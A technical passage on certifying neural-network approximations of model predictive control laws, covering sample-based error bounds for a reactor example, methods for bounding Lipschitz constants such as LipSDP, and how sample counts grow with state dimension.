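On a cubic grid, the point farthest from the samples is the centre of a cell, which is half a diagonal from each corner. A four-dimensional cube of side s has a diagonal of 2s, so the covering radius equals the grid spacing. A grid over all permitted states would have about (0.4/0.0060122)⁴ ≈ 19.6 million points, but the MPC problem has no solution at some of them. On a coarse grid of 21⁴ = 194,481 points, the designers kept 60,626, or 31%, as an estimate of the feasible set. The same fraction of the fine grid is about 6.1 million points, close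 to the 6,417,883 samples they used.

Labelling this many states takes about 37 hours on one processor thread, based on the average of 20.73 ms that the MPC needed per solution in simulation. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 2,305 weights and biases in total. After training, its largest sample error was 0.0013759 and its Lipschitz constant was at most 3.4999, so it passed both checks.

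With these values in place of the limits, the bound is

0.0013759 + (3.1531 + 3.4999) · 0.0060122 ≈ 0.0414.

About 97% of it comes from how much the error could grow between samples. The designers had reserved seven times as much for the sample error as the network needed. If they had known this beforehand, they could have used a radius of 0.0073, which takes about 2.9 million samples instead of 6.4 million.

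### Why the observed error is so much smaller

The largest error at the 16,000 states visited in simulation was 0.000862, about 1/58 of the certified bound of 0.05. A gap like this is expected because the proof adds the Lipschitz constants of the control law and the network, as if the two always changed in opposite directions at their maximum rates. A well-trained network mostly changes in the same direction as the law. Where both rise with slope 3, for example, the error does not grow, but the formula allows it to grow by more than 6 per unit of distance.

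The gap does not measure how loose the bound is, because 0.000862 is not the uniform error. The simulated states cover the domain poorly because they come from 100 trajectories of 160 steps that all approach the same reference point.

Small observed errors do not confirm the assumed Lipschitz constants either. If the MPC law were ten times as steep as estimated in some region that no trajectory entered, the simulation would have given the same result. The paper takes the absence of violations as support for the theorem's conditions along the evaluated trajectories, and the simulation provides no evidence that those conditions hold elsewhere.

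In the paper's drone example, the largest observed error was 1.35 N against a bound of 3 N, a much smaller gap. The network's outputs differ from its training labels by up to 1.92 N, so most of the bound reflects errors the network actually makes.

### An estimated slope for the reference law

The inequality is a theorem, but the figure of 0.05 for the reactor depends on unverified assumptions. The designers computed the sample error at every training state and derived a rigorous upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. However, they only estimated the reference law's Lipschitz constant and the domain, and they did not verify a further condition on where the samples lie.

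The certificate needs an upper bound on L_κ, but the steepest slope found at 10,000 states is only a lower bound, apart from numerical error. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that sampling a function gives only a lower confidence bound on its Lipschitz constant unless the sample includes every point.

More samples bring the estimate closer to the true constant, but slowly. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that the steepest slope between pairs of n random samples in d dimensions falls short of the true constant by more than a tolerance τ. The bound is 3 exp(−ncτ^(2d−1)), where the constant c depends on d. With four states, the exponent of τ is 7, so halving the tolerance takes 128 times as many samples for the same guarantee.

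MPC laws are especially hard to sample because their slope can change abruptly wherever a constraint becomes active. The reactor's MPC has 101 constraints, made up of ten limits at each of ten steps and one terminal condition. Each combination of active constraints has its own formula for the slope, and the steepest combination may apply only in a thin region of the domain. Even one-dimensional laws can have many pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) gives a problem with one parameter, 16 decision variables and 32 constraints whose solution has 266 affine regions.

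The reactor's bound has some room for an underestimate, because the network fitted its samples better than required. The bound stays within 0.05 as long as the true L_κ is at most

(0.05 − 0.0013759)/0.0060122 − 3.4999 ≈ 4.59.

The budget therefore still holds even if the estimate is too low by almost a third of the true value. The paper does not prove that the true constant is below 4.59, but this is a much weaker requirement than L_κ ≤ 3.1531.

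For linear MPC, a designer can replace the estimate with a proved constant. Fabiani and Goulart show that a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers, computes the control law's exact Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. For a system with one input and four states, the ∞-norm constant is also valid for Euclidean distances and is at most twice the exact Euclidean constant.

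Computing the Lipschitz constant can be very slow. Li and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within about 4.8% of the true constant, even for a control law with a single state. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if either the number of constraints or the number of decision variables is fixed. A certificate can use a looser upper bound, though, and the theorem does not rule out a fast way to find one. None of these results covers the reactor, whose model is nonlinear.

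### Samples on the wrong side of a boundary

An MPC law that jumps has no Lipschitz constant over the whole domain, so Alsmeier and colleagues use only local constants in their 2026 theorem. They therefore require every state to have a sample that is within distance δ and in the same neighbourhood of smooth behaviour.

A cover of radius δ does not guarantee this. Suppose a one-dimensional law changes its active constraints at 0.11, the samples are at 0 and 0.2, and δ = 0.1. The state 0.105 is within δ of the sample at 0.2, but that sample lies beyond the boundary. The sample at 0 is on the same side as the state but 0.105 away, which is more than δ. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests a denser cover, with η below δ. For the reactor, the designers set η = δ. Halving η would multiply the number of samples by sixteen, to about 103 million. Even that might not be enough, because the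 smooth regions can have any shape.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be where the law has a kink but no jump. The straight line from a state to its sample then crosses from one smooth region to another. If the line stays in the domain and L_κ bounds the slope in every region it crosses, the law changes along each piece by at most L_κ times the length of that piece, and adding the pieces gives the same bound as before. The argument fails at a jump because the input changes by a fixed amount over zero distance.

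The trained network provides some evidence against large jumps in the reactor's law. Neighbouring samples are about 0.006 apart, so the network's outputs there differ by at most 3.4999 · 0.0060122 ≈ 0.021. Each label is within 0.0013759 of the network's output, so neighbouring labels differ by at most about 0.024. A jump of 0.10 along a surface between neighbouring samples would normally make their labels differ by more than that. There could still be a jump around a pocket so small that it contains no sample.

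The paper's closed-loop theorem assumes that the states at which the law is irregular have zero total volume and that random noise with a continuous distribution disturbs the system. The system then avoids those states with probability one. The theorem still requires a suitable sample for every regular state, so noise does not remove the problem of samples on the wrong side of a boundary.

### An estimated domain

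MPC theory shows that if the network's error stays within the budget, the exact set of feasible states is invariant, meaning that the state never leaves it. The reactor's samples cover only an estimate of this set, obtained from grid points 0.02 mol/L apart. If the state leaves the estimated set, there may be no sample nearby, and the error bound no longer applies. A state just inside the edge may also lack a nearby sample, because the designers discarded the grid points outside the estimate, and one of those may have been the nearest. All 16,000 simulated states stayed within the estimated set, but this is evidence only about those trajectories.

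Samples can prove invariance if the check includes a margin. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) describes the set by an inequality h(x) ≤ 0 and requires the next state from every sample to satisfy it by a margin. Lipschitz constants of h and the closed loop then limit how much the value of h at the next state can change between samples. Samples can be sparser deep inside the set, where the margin is larger.

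For the reactor, the estimated constants give a rough estimate of the required margin. The model's next state changes by at most 1.11 times a change in the state plus 0.05 times a change in the input, so the closed loop under the MPC has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.11 + 0.05 · 3.1531 ≈ 1.27. On the coarse grid, a state can be up to 0.02 from the nearest grid point, so its next state can differ from that point's next state by up to 0.025. The network's error and the external disturbance add 0.05 · 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.0035. From each grid point, the MPC would therefore have to bring the state at least 0.029 mol/L inside the set's boundary, which is about 7% of each concentration's range. The paper does not report such a check.

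## Computing Lipschitz constants and incremental constraints

The sample-based certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and a looser bound requires more samples. The bound that takes the least computation is a product of one number per layer, while the exact constant can be infeasible to compute even for small networks. Most practical methods take more computation than the product but less than the exact constant. Some also describe the network in more detail than a single constant can, which makes it possible to prove stability without samples or a reference law.

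### Multiplying the layer norms

A feedforward network alternates affine maps, z = Wh + b, with layers of neurons. For Euclidean distances, the affine map stretches the difference between two inputs by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. ReLU and tanh neurons never enlarge a difference. A network with k weight matrices therefore satisfies

L_NN ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants the trivial bound. It is usually loose because it assumes the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

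Two neurons are enough to see this. The control law u = −x, clipped to [−1, 1], is the ReLU network

u = max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, −1 − x) − 1.

Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its layers' norms is 2, because the weights are (−1, −1) in the first layer and (1, −1) in the second, each with norm √2. A change in x moves the inputs of both neurons by the same amount, and the second layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. When both neurons are active, the two changes cancel and u stays constant, whereas the product is as large as if they added up. This overestimate compounds with depth, so ten copies of the network in a chain still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

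The product depends on the weights, not only on the function they compute. The same clipped law can be written as 1 − max(0, 2 − max(0, 1 − x)), where all the weights are 1 or −1, so the product is 1.

### Restricting the region

A neuron's slope is less uncertain on a small region than on the whole domain. If the state lies in a known box, interval arithmetic gives a range for each neuron's input. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 throughout the box if its input stays positive and slope 0 if its input stays negative. The slope remains uncertain only for neurons whose input can change sign.

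For x between −3 and −2, both neurons of the clipped law stay active, so the network is affine there with slope −1 + 1 = 0. Its local Lipschitz constant on this interval is therefore 0, although its global constant is 1. Restricting the input range also tightens the slope bounds for smooth neurons. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 in general, but between 0.07 and 0.42 if the neuron's input is between 1 and 2.

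### The exact constant

The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a convex domain is the largest slope norm among its affine pieces, so a program could in principle find it by checking every piece. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, n hyperplanes mark where the neurons switch, and they cut the input space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of n items. For 100 neurons and four inputs, this is about 4.1 million pieces, which a computer can check one by one.

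The count grows roughly like n^d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) had already shown that the problem is NP-hard for one hidden layer.

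With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any given factor is NP-hard, according to the 2025 paper. Depth can also make the problem hard with only one input. Li and colleagues chain tent-shaped functions that repeatedly fold the interval [0, 1], so the number of affine pieces grows exponentially with the number of tents. They use such networks to derive their limit on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of an MPC law, so the limit also applies to the networks.

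The difficulty of computing a Lipschitz constant can depend on the norm. For the convex network f(x) = Σ max(0, a_rᵀx), the gradient is the sum of the vectors a_r of the active neurons. If changes in the input are measured in the 1-norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value that any entry of the gradient can have. To find it, one sums the positive and negative weights separately for each coordinate and takes the largest absolute sum. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this case takes only polynomial time. For the Euclidean norm, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

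These theorems concern the worst networks of each type, and many trained networks may be easier. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes exact local constants by mixed-integer programming, but it proves a strong limit on fast approximation in the 1-norm and ∞-norm. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that a later method comes close to mixed-integer accuracy on larger networks. That method bounds the network's derivatives layer by layer and splits the region where the bounds are too loose.

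### One inequality per neuron

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bounds the constant without listing pieces. Take two inputs to the network. Let Δz be the resulting difference in one neuron's input and Δφ the difference in its output. If the neuron's slopes lie in [0, 1], then Δφ has the same sign as Δz and is no larger. Δφ and Δz − Δφ therefore never have opposite signs, which gives

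Δφ(Δz − Δφ) ≥ 0.

For slopes between α and β, the corresponding inequality is (Δφ − αΔz)(βΔz − Δφ) ≥ 0.

To prove that the whole network has Lipschitz constant √ρ, it is enough to find a number λ_i ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δu‖² − 2 Σ λ_i Δφ_i(Δz_i − Δφ_i) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δφ_i. The sum is never negative for the real network, so the inequality implies ‖Δu‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². Since Δu and every Δz_i are linear in Δx and the Δφ_i, the left-hand side is a quadratic form. It is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle.

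For the clipped law, the proof fits on one line. Both neurons have Δz = −Δx, and Δu = Δφ₁ − Δφ₂. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1,

Δx² − Δu² = 2Δφ₁(−Δx − Δφ₁) + 2Δφ₂(−Δx − Δφ₂) + (Δx + Δφ₁ + Δφ₂)².

The first two terms come from the neuron inequalities and the third is a square, so |Δu| ≤ |Δx|. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, 1, while the layer product gives 2.

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues took 5.2 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 735 seconds, about 141 times as long, for one with 3,000. A faster version with a single λ per layer took 473 seconds for the 3,000-neuron network. For a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, they bounded five-layer pieces separately and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes, but the multiplication brings back some of the looseness of multiplying bounds layer by layer.

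They also report that their bounds for classifiers of handwritten digits were very close to ‖W_k⋯W₁‖, the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. But the true constant of a ReLU network can be smaller than this norm. For example, the network u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) computes −x and has constant 1, yet its weight matrices multiply to −2. LipSDP also gives 2 for this network, because its inequalities allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, although the two are never active together. The inequalities allow every neuron to have slope 1 in any network, so LipSDP can never return less than ‖W_k⋯W₁‖. Its bounds for the digit classifiers were therefore close to the lowest it could return, but the true constants may be lower.

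### The error in the coupled version

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version that adds inequalities for pairs of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons have the same activation function. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed that these inequalities are false. The proposed inequality for two neurons is

(Δφ₁ − Δφ₂)[(Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δφ₁ − Δφ₂)] ≥ 0.

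It requires the neuron whose input rises more to have an output that rises at least as much. This can fail when the neurons start from different values. In the paper's counterexample, one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1. The first output stays at zero while the second rises by 1, so the left-hand side is (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper's version of the expression is twice as large. It prints −2 where its own numbers give −3, but the inequality fails either way.)

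The error can produce badly wrong certificates. In the clipped law, Δz₁ = Δz₂, so the left-hand side of the false inequality is −Δu². Adding it with a suitable weight cancels −‖Δu‖² in the LipSDP condition, which then holds for every ρ ≥ 0, including ρ = 0, so the method would wrongly certify that the law is constant. Pauli and colleagues found this failure in a tanh network that has nearly the same weights and approximates a cosine.

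The versions with one λ per neuron or one per layer remain valid, as *ECLipsE* (2024) also notes. The timings above come from these versions.

### Faster and more local successors

*ECLipsE* replaces LipSDP's single large matrix inequality with a sequence of small ones, each involving only neighbouring layers. Its running time grows linearly with depth. A faster variant uses an explicit formula at each step instead of a solver, but its bounds are looser.

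Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine this decomposition with local slopes. Their algorithm bounds each neuron's input over a ball of network inputs, uses that range to narrow the neuron's slope interval, and passes a matrix with this information to the next layer. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods, and tighter bounds than global methods. For small enough balls, their bound approached the norm of the network's derivative matrix at the centre, the smallest value any valid bound could take.

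That agreement depends on where the ball lies. In the two-neuron network that computes −x, both neurons can be either active or inactive within any ball around zero, so a bound of this type stays at 2 however small the ball is. Splitting the ball at zero would remove the problem.

Other fields use these tools too. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) bounds the sensitivity of a network that predicts the state of a power grid, and narrows the neurons' slope intervals to tighten the bound. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) applies LipSDP to a learned heating and cooling policy, but estimates the building's Lipschitz constants from recorded data, so any guarantee that relies on them is conditional on the accuracy of those estimates.

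### What a single constant leaves out

An incremental quadratic constraint is an inequality

[Δx; Δu]ᵀ Q [Δx; Δu] ≥ 0

that holds for every pair of inputs to a function, where [Δx; Δu] stacks the input and output differences into one vector and Q is a fixed symmetric matrix. A Lipschitz bound is the case L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δu‖² ≥ 0. Other choices of Q can express facts that one constant cannot.

An incremental constraint can bound a network's sensitivity to each input separately. Suppose a network responds weakly to position p and strongly to velocity v, with |Δu| ≤ 0.1|Δp| + 3|Δv|. Then Δu² ≤ 0.02Δp² + 18Δv², while a single Lipschitz constant has to allow a slope of 3 in position as well.

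Q can also link several outputs. If a network always moves two actuators by equal and opposite amounts, it satisfies −(Δu₁ + Δu₂)² ≥ 0. When only the sum u₁ + u₂ affects the system, this constraint implies that the network has no effect. A Lipschitz constant of √2 alone would allow the sum to change by up to 2‖Δx‖.

The sign of a network's slope matters in feedback control, but a Lipschitz constant bounds only its size. Suppose that the network controls the unstable system x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the earlier sections, and that its slope always lies between −0.9 and −0.5. The closed loop then multiplies the difference between two trajectories by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 at each step. The Lipschitz constant 0.9 also allows a slope of +0.9, which would give a factor of 2.1. A smaller constant would not help, because the controller u = 0 satisfies every Lipschitz bound and leaves the system unstable.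 A Lipschitz bound alone therefore cannot prove that a controller stabilises an unstable system.

### Stability without a reference law

The slope interval in this example leads directly to a stability proof. The network satisfies (Δu + 0.9Δx)(−0.5Δx − Δu) ≥ 0, and expanding both sides confirms that

0.49Δx² − (1.2Δx + Δu)² = 3.5(Δu + 0.9Δx)(−0.5Δx − Δu) + 2.5(Δu + 0.5Δx)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so the distance between any two trajectories shrinks to at most 0.7 times its previous value at each step. The proof uses no reference law, approximation error or samples.

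With several states, a quadratic function V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx takes the place of Δx², where P is a positive definite matrix. The model Δx⁺ = AΔx + BΔu gives the next difference. It is enough to find P and multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that, for some γ < 1,

γV(Δx) − V(Δx⁺) − Σ λ_i Δφ_i(Δz_i − Δφ_i) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δφ_i. For a fixed γ, this is again a semidefinite program, and the solver finds the Lyapunov function and the multipliers together. Bounding the Lipschitz constant first and testing the loop afterwards would discard the information about direction and sign.

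The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every neuron. The usual alternative is a small-gain test, which requires the product of the network's Lipschitz constant and the system's amplification to be less than 1. This test scales to deep networks but ignores how the network and the system interact. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) presents an intermediate method that includes the small-gain test as a special case. It decomposes the large condition with fast Lipschitz algorithms, so the size of the matrix inequalities for the closed loop depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers, not its depth. The method also covers uncertain components such as actuator saturation and delays, and bounds how strongly a change in the disturbance can affect the output.

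Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which trajectories approach each other without settling at a common point, so a proof about pairs of trajectories does not always establish where they end up. They add the assumption that at least one trajectory converges. The scalar example does not need this assumption, because a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point.

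A constraint that holds for all inputs is also too weak for many real controllers. The clipped law has slope zero outside its linear range, so a slope constraint that covers it must also allow u = 0. Under the clipped law, the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u diverges from any state above 5, where an input of −1 cannot stop the growth. A valid proof has to use local slopes and show that the state stays in the region where they hold.

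In *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, Gu and Kumar (2024) avoid the sign problem by adding the network's output to that of a conventional stabilising controller, so the network can improve performance but is not needed for stability. They use a matrix inequality to find the largest Lipschitz constant the network may have, then train the network within this limit. In the scalar example, with −0.7x as the conventional controller, the network's constant must stay below 0.5, the same limit as for the slope of the approximation error.

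A reference law can still be useful as a standard of comparison. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) bounds the gap between the network's closed loop and a trusted one that starts from the same state. It splits the difference between the two loops' control inputs into the network's response to the gap and its approximation error at the reference trajectory's output. In the scalar example, the slope interval ensures that the gap after each step is at most 0.7 times the previous gap plus ε, the bound on the approximation error, so the gap never exceeds ε/0.3 ≈ 3.3ε. The error bound has to hold only along the reference trajectories, because the slope constraint covers the states around them. The paper tests its approach on a robot arm and a simulated Apollo lander.

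### A semidefinite bound on the distance to an MPC law

Quadratic constraints can describe an MPC law as well as a network, which suggests a way to bound their difference without sampling. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, consider a linear system with a quadratic cost and limits on the input. They seek numbers γ_x and γ such that

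‖κ_NN(x) − κ(x)‖² ≤ γ_x‖x‖² + γ

for every state in a box. With γ = 0 and a small enough γ_x, this is the kind of bound that the earlier proof of convergence to the origin needs.

The MPC problem is to choose a plan z, a vector of future inputs, that minimises zᵀHz + zᵀhx subject to Lz ≤ b, where L is here a matrix of constraint coefficients and b ≥ 0. The optimal plan satisfies Lz ≤ b, and it also satisfies zᵀHz + zᵀhx ≤ 0 because the plan z = 0 is always allowed and has cost zero. The semidefinite program combines these two facts with inequalities for the neurons and for the box of states, and minimises a weighted sum of γ_x and γ. Unlike the mixed-integer method of Fabiani and Goulart, the method is not restricted to ReLU networks.

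Drummond and colleagues tested the method on a system with two states, a horizon of ten steps and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. They trained ten networks at each of five sizes, from 3 to 100 neurons. The program returned γ = 0 every time, and its bound was always above the largest error found by sampling. The bound was fairly close to that error for small networks but far above it for large ones. They attribute the wider gap to the growing number of neurons that the program describes only approximately.

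A more basic limitation is that the bound at every state is at least as large as the network's output. This is because the plan z = 0 satisfies both facts that the method uses about the MPC, so the bound must also hold for a controller that always applies zero. If the MPC law is −0.7x and the network copies it perfectly, the true error is zero, but the method cannot prove a bound below 0.7|x|, and the scalar stability proof tolerates errors only up to 0.5|x|. More accurate training cannot remove this gap, which probably contributes to the poor results for the larger networks.

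The full optimality conditions of the MPC problem would exclude the zero controller. They use a multiplier for each input limit, which must be zero unless the limit is active, and the multipliers must balance the gradient of the cost. These conditions are all linear or quadratic, so a semidefinite program could include them, but it would need an extra variable for each limit.

### Training within a prescribed constant

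Designers can also set a limit on the Lipschitz constant first and then train a network that stays within it. The simplest method rescales the weights during training to keep the layer product below the limit, which reduces accuracy somewhat if the limit is small. Because the product often overestimates the true constant, the network's actual slopes may stay well below the limit. For instance, the two-neuron version of the clipped law has a true constant of 1, but a limit of 1 would exclude it because its layer product is larger.

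Pauli and colleagues use the valid form of LipSDP instead. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent improves the accuracy of the first copy, a semidefinite program adjusts the second to satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and further updates draw the two copies together. The second copy satisfies the condition throughout training, so it is the copy to deploy.

A variant penalises the Lipschitz bound instead of fixing it. On handwritten digits, it reduced the bound from 96.6 to 8.74 while test accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%, but training time rose from 56 seconds to 43 minutes. An ordinary penalty on large weights achieved a similar bound of 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58%. These results are for classifiers, which need only the right label, whereas a controller has to reproduce the reference law's values.

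Direct parameterisation avoids the repeated semidefinite programs. The designer writes the weights as functions of free parameters in such a way that every choice of parameters satisfies the limit, and then trains as usual. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, describe three kinds of layer with constant at most 1:

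- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value.
- Orthogonal layers use matrices whose rows or columns are orthonormal, so that all their singular values are 1.
- Sandwich layers place the neurons between two matrices that together satisfy the Lipschitz condition, although one of them alone may have a norm above 1.

Multiplying the network's input and output by √γ then makes the overall constant at most γ. Clipping the controller's output to the input limits does not increase this constant. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these networks can represent fewer functions than unconstrained ones, and suggest a larger Lipschitz limit for the controller if the original proves too restrictive.

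### Choosing the norm

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, but state limits usually form a box, which is a ball in the ∞-norm. A box that extends r from its centre in each of n directions has corners at Euclidean distance √n · r from the centre. A Euclidean constant L₂ therefore bounds the change in output from the centre by L₂√n · r, which is 2L₂r in four dimensions.

The Euclidean bound is loosest when the controller depends mainly on one state. For an affine law with one output and gradient g, the largest change from the centre of the box is exactly r times the sum of the absolute entries of g. If g = (3, 0, 0, 0), the largest change is 3r, but the Euclidean bound gives 6r. If all four entries are 1.5, the Euclidean norm is again 3, and the bound of 6r is exact.

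Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula for converting their bound to other norms, but it is not valid for all of them. It implies that a network has the same Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm as in the Euclidean norm, yet the function f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, 0) has a constant of 2 in the ∞-norm and √2 in the Euclidean norm. Multiplying the Euclidean constant L₂ by √n, where n is the number of inputs, gives a valid ∞-norm bound. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) provides semidefinite bounds for the ∞-norm directly.

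When the bound is a product of layer norms, using the ∞-norm throughout is often worse than converting a Euclidean bound. The ∞-norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which can grow quickly with layer width. A 100 × 100 matrix with entries ±0.1 and orthogonal columns has Euclidean norm 1 but ∞-norm 10. For three such layers, the product is 1 with the Euclidean norm and 1,000 with the ∞-norm. Converting a Euclidean bound adds a factor of √n only once, at the input, where n is the number of states, not neurons. Gu and Kumar switched from ∞-norm layer products to a semidefinite Euclidean bound for their quadcopter and report that the bound became more than 2,400 times less conservative. They do not separate the effect of the norm from that of the semidefinite program.

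## Where Lipschitz-based bounds fail

A tighter estimate of L_NN shrinks only one term of the sample-based certificate. Even if the designer knew both Lipschitz constants exactly, much of the certificate's looseness would remain, and it would still need many samples in high dimension.

### Slopes do not determine values

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function changes between two states, but not its value at either one. Adding a fixed number to a controller's output does not change any difference κ_NN(x) − κ_NN(y), so the Lipschitz constant stays the same while the error shifts by that number at every state.

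In the scalar loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the reference law κ(x) = −0.7x and the network κ_NN(x) = −0.7x + 0.6 both have Lipschitz constant 0.7. The error κ_NN − κ has Lipschitz constant zero, so the network satisfies any Lipschitz bound that the reference law satisfies. But the closed loop with the network is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.6, and its trajectories converge to 1.2, outside the domain [−1, 1].

One known value of the error is enough to fix the offset. If L_e is the Lipschitz constant of the error and x₀ is a state where the error has been measured, then ‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x₀)‖ + L_e‖x − x₀‖ at every other state. Fabiani and Goulart, working on linear systems with uncertain matrices, use the origin as x₀ and assume that training enforces e(0) = 0. But a single measurement is of little use far from x₀. On [−1, 1], if e(0) = 0 and L_e = 1.6, the bound at the endpoints is 1.6, while the stability proof requires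 an error of at most 0.5 there. The sample-based certificate avoids this problem because every state is close to a sample.

### Slopes that cancel

The certificate uses L_κ + L_NN in place of L_e, which is usually smaller. By the triangle inequality, the exact constants satisfy

|L_κ − L_NN| ≤ L_e ≤ L_κ + L_NN,

and a good network can be near the lower end. For κ(x) = −0.7x and κ_NN(x) = −0.72x, the sum is 1.42 but L_e is only 0.02. A designer who knew L_e could use samples 71 times farther apart.

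In the reactor data of Alsmeier and colleagues, the network's error is at most 0.0013759 at every sample, so it changes by at most 0.0027518 between neighbouring samples, which are 0.0060122 apart. The average rate of change between them is therefore at most 0.46 per unit of distance, whereas the certificate uses a bound of 6.65. If 0.46 bounded the error's slope everywhere, the certified error would be 0.0041 instead of 0.0414.

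However, the average rate of change between samples does not bound the slope between them. The error 0.001 · sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope reaches 1, and samples at multiples of π/1000 all give zero. The designer therefore has to compute L_e from the formulas of both laws. A linear MPC law and a ReLU network are both affine on polyhedra, so L_e is the largest norm of the difference between their gain matrices over all pairs of overlapping polyhedra. Mixed-integer programming can find this maximum. A nonlinear MPC law usually has no such formula, so the designer can only bound L_e by the sum of the two laws' Lipschitz constants.

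Even an exact L_e can give a loose error bound. A network's values can stay close to the reference law while its slope is wrong on many small pieces, and L_e equals the largest slope error on any piece.

### The number of samples in higher dimensions

In n dimensions, the diagonal of a cube is √n times its side. A cubic grid with covering radius δ therefore has spacing 2δ/√n, and a box of side a needs about

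(a√n / (2δ))ⁿ

points. The table applies this to the reactor's values, a = 0.4 and δ = 0.0060122, for different numbers of states. The last column assumes that each label takes 20.73 ms, the reactor's average, although an MPC problem with more states would normally take longer.

| States | Grid points | Labelling time on one processor thread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 × 10³ | 46 seconds |
| 4 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 4.7 days |
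| 6 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 190 years |
| 12 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ years |

(The reactor needed only 6.4 million samples because its MPC problem has no solution in much of the box.)

Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge this growth and give it as (R/δ)ⁿ for a domain of width R. They point out that it affects only the work done in advance, since the time needed to evaluate the trained network doesn't depend on the number of training samples. For a cubic grid, their expression omits a factor of (√n/2)ⁿ, which is 1 for four states and 729 for twelve.

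Arranging the points more efficiently helps only a little. Each sample covers a ball of radius δ, so the number of samples is at least the volume of the box divided by the volume of the ball. This minimum is 1.7 × 10¹⁰ for six states and 5.6 × 10²¹ for twelve.

Labelling is easy to parallelize, and 10,000 threads would finish the six-state grid in about a week. A larger error budget or flatter control laws also help, because making the radius ten times as large divides the number of points by 10ⁿ. Even then, a twelve-state grid would have 5.5 × 10¹² points. At the original spacing, a grid is therefore practical only up to about six states, far short of the twelve needed for a system such as a quadcopter, with its position, orientation and velocities.

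Random samples are less efficient than a grid. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses random samples to certify that a learned Lyapunov function decreases throughout a region. With N samples and n state variables, the uncertainty in the bound shrinks as N^(−1/(n+2)). A robot arm with two joints has ten state variables in the paper's formulation, so halving the uncertainty takes 2^12 = 4,096 times as many samples.

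They write that 10,000 to 100,000 samples give useful bounds for this arm if the network's layers have limited norms. Their own formula makes that doubtful. With 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, the factor that depends on the number of samples is still 0.44. It multiplies a constant that includes the Lipschitz constant times the diameter of the region, which is already the largest change possible within the region. The result also requires the observed violation to be the largest among the samples. If it were their average, it would tend to the mean over the region and could stay below the supremum however many samples there were.

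### What samples leave open about the reference law

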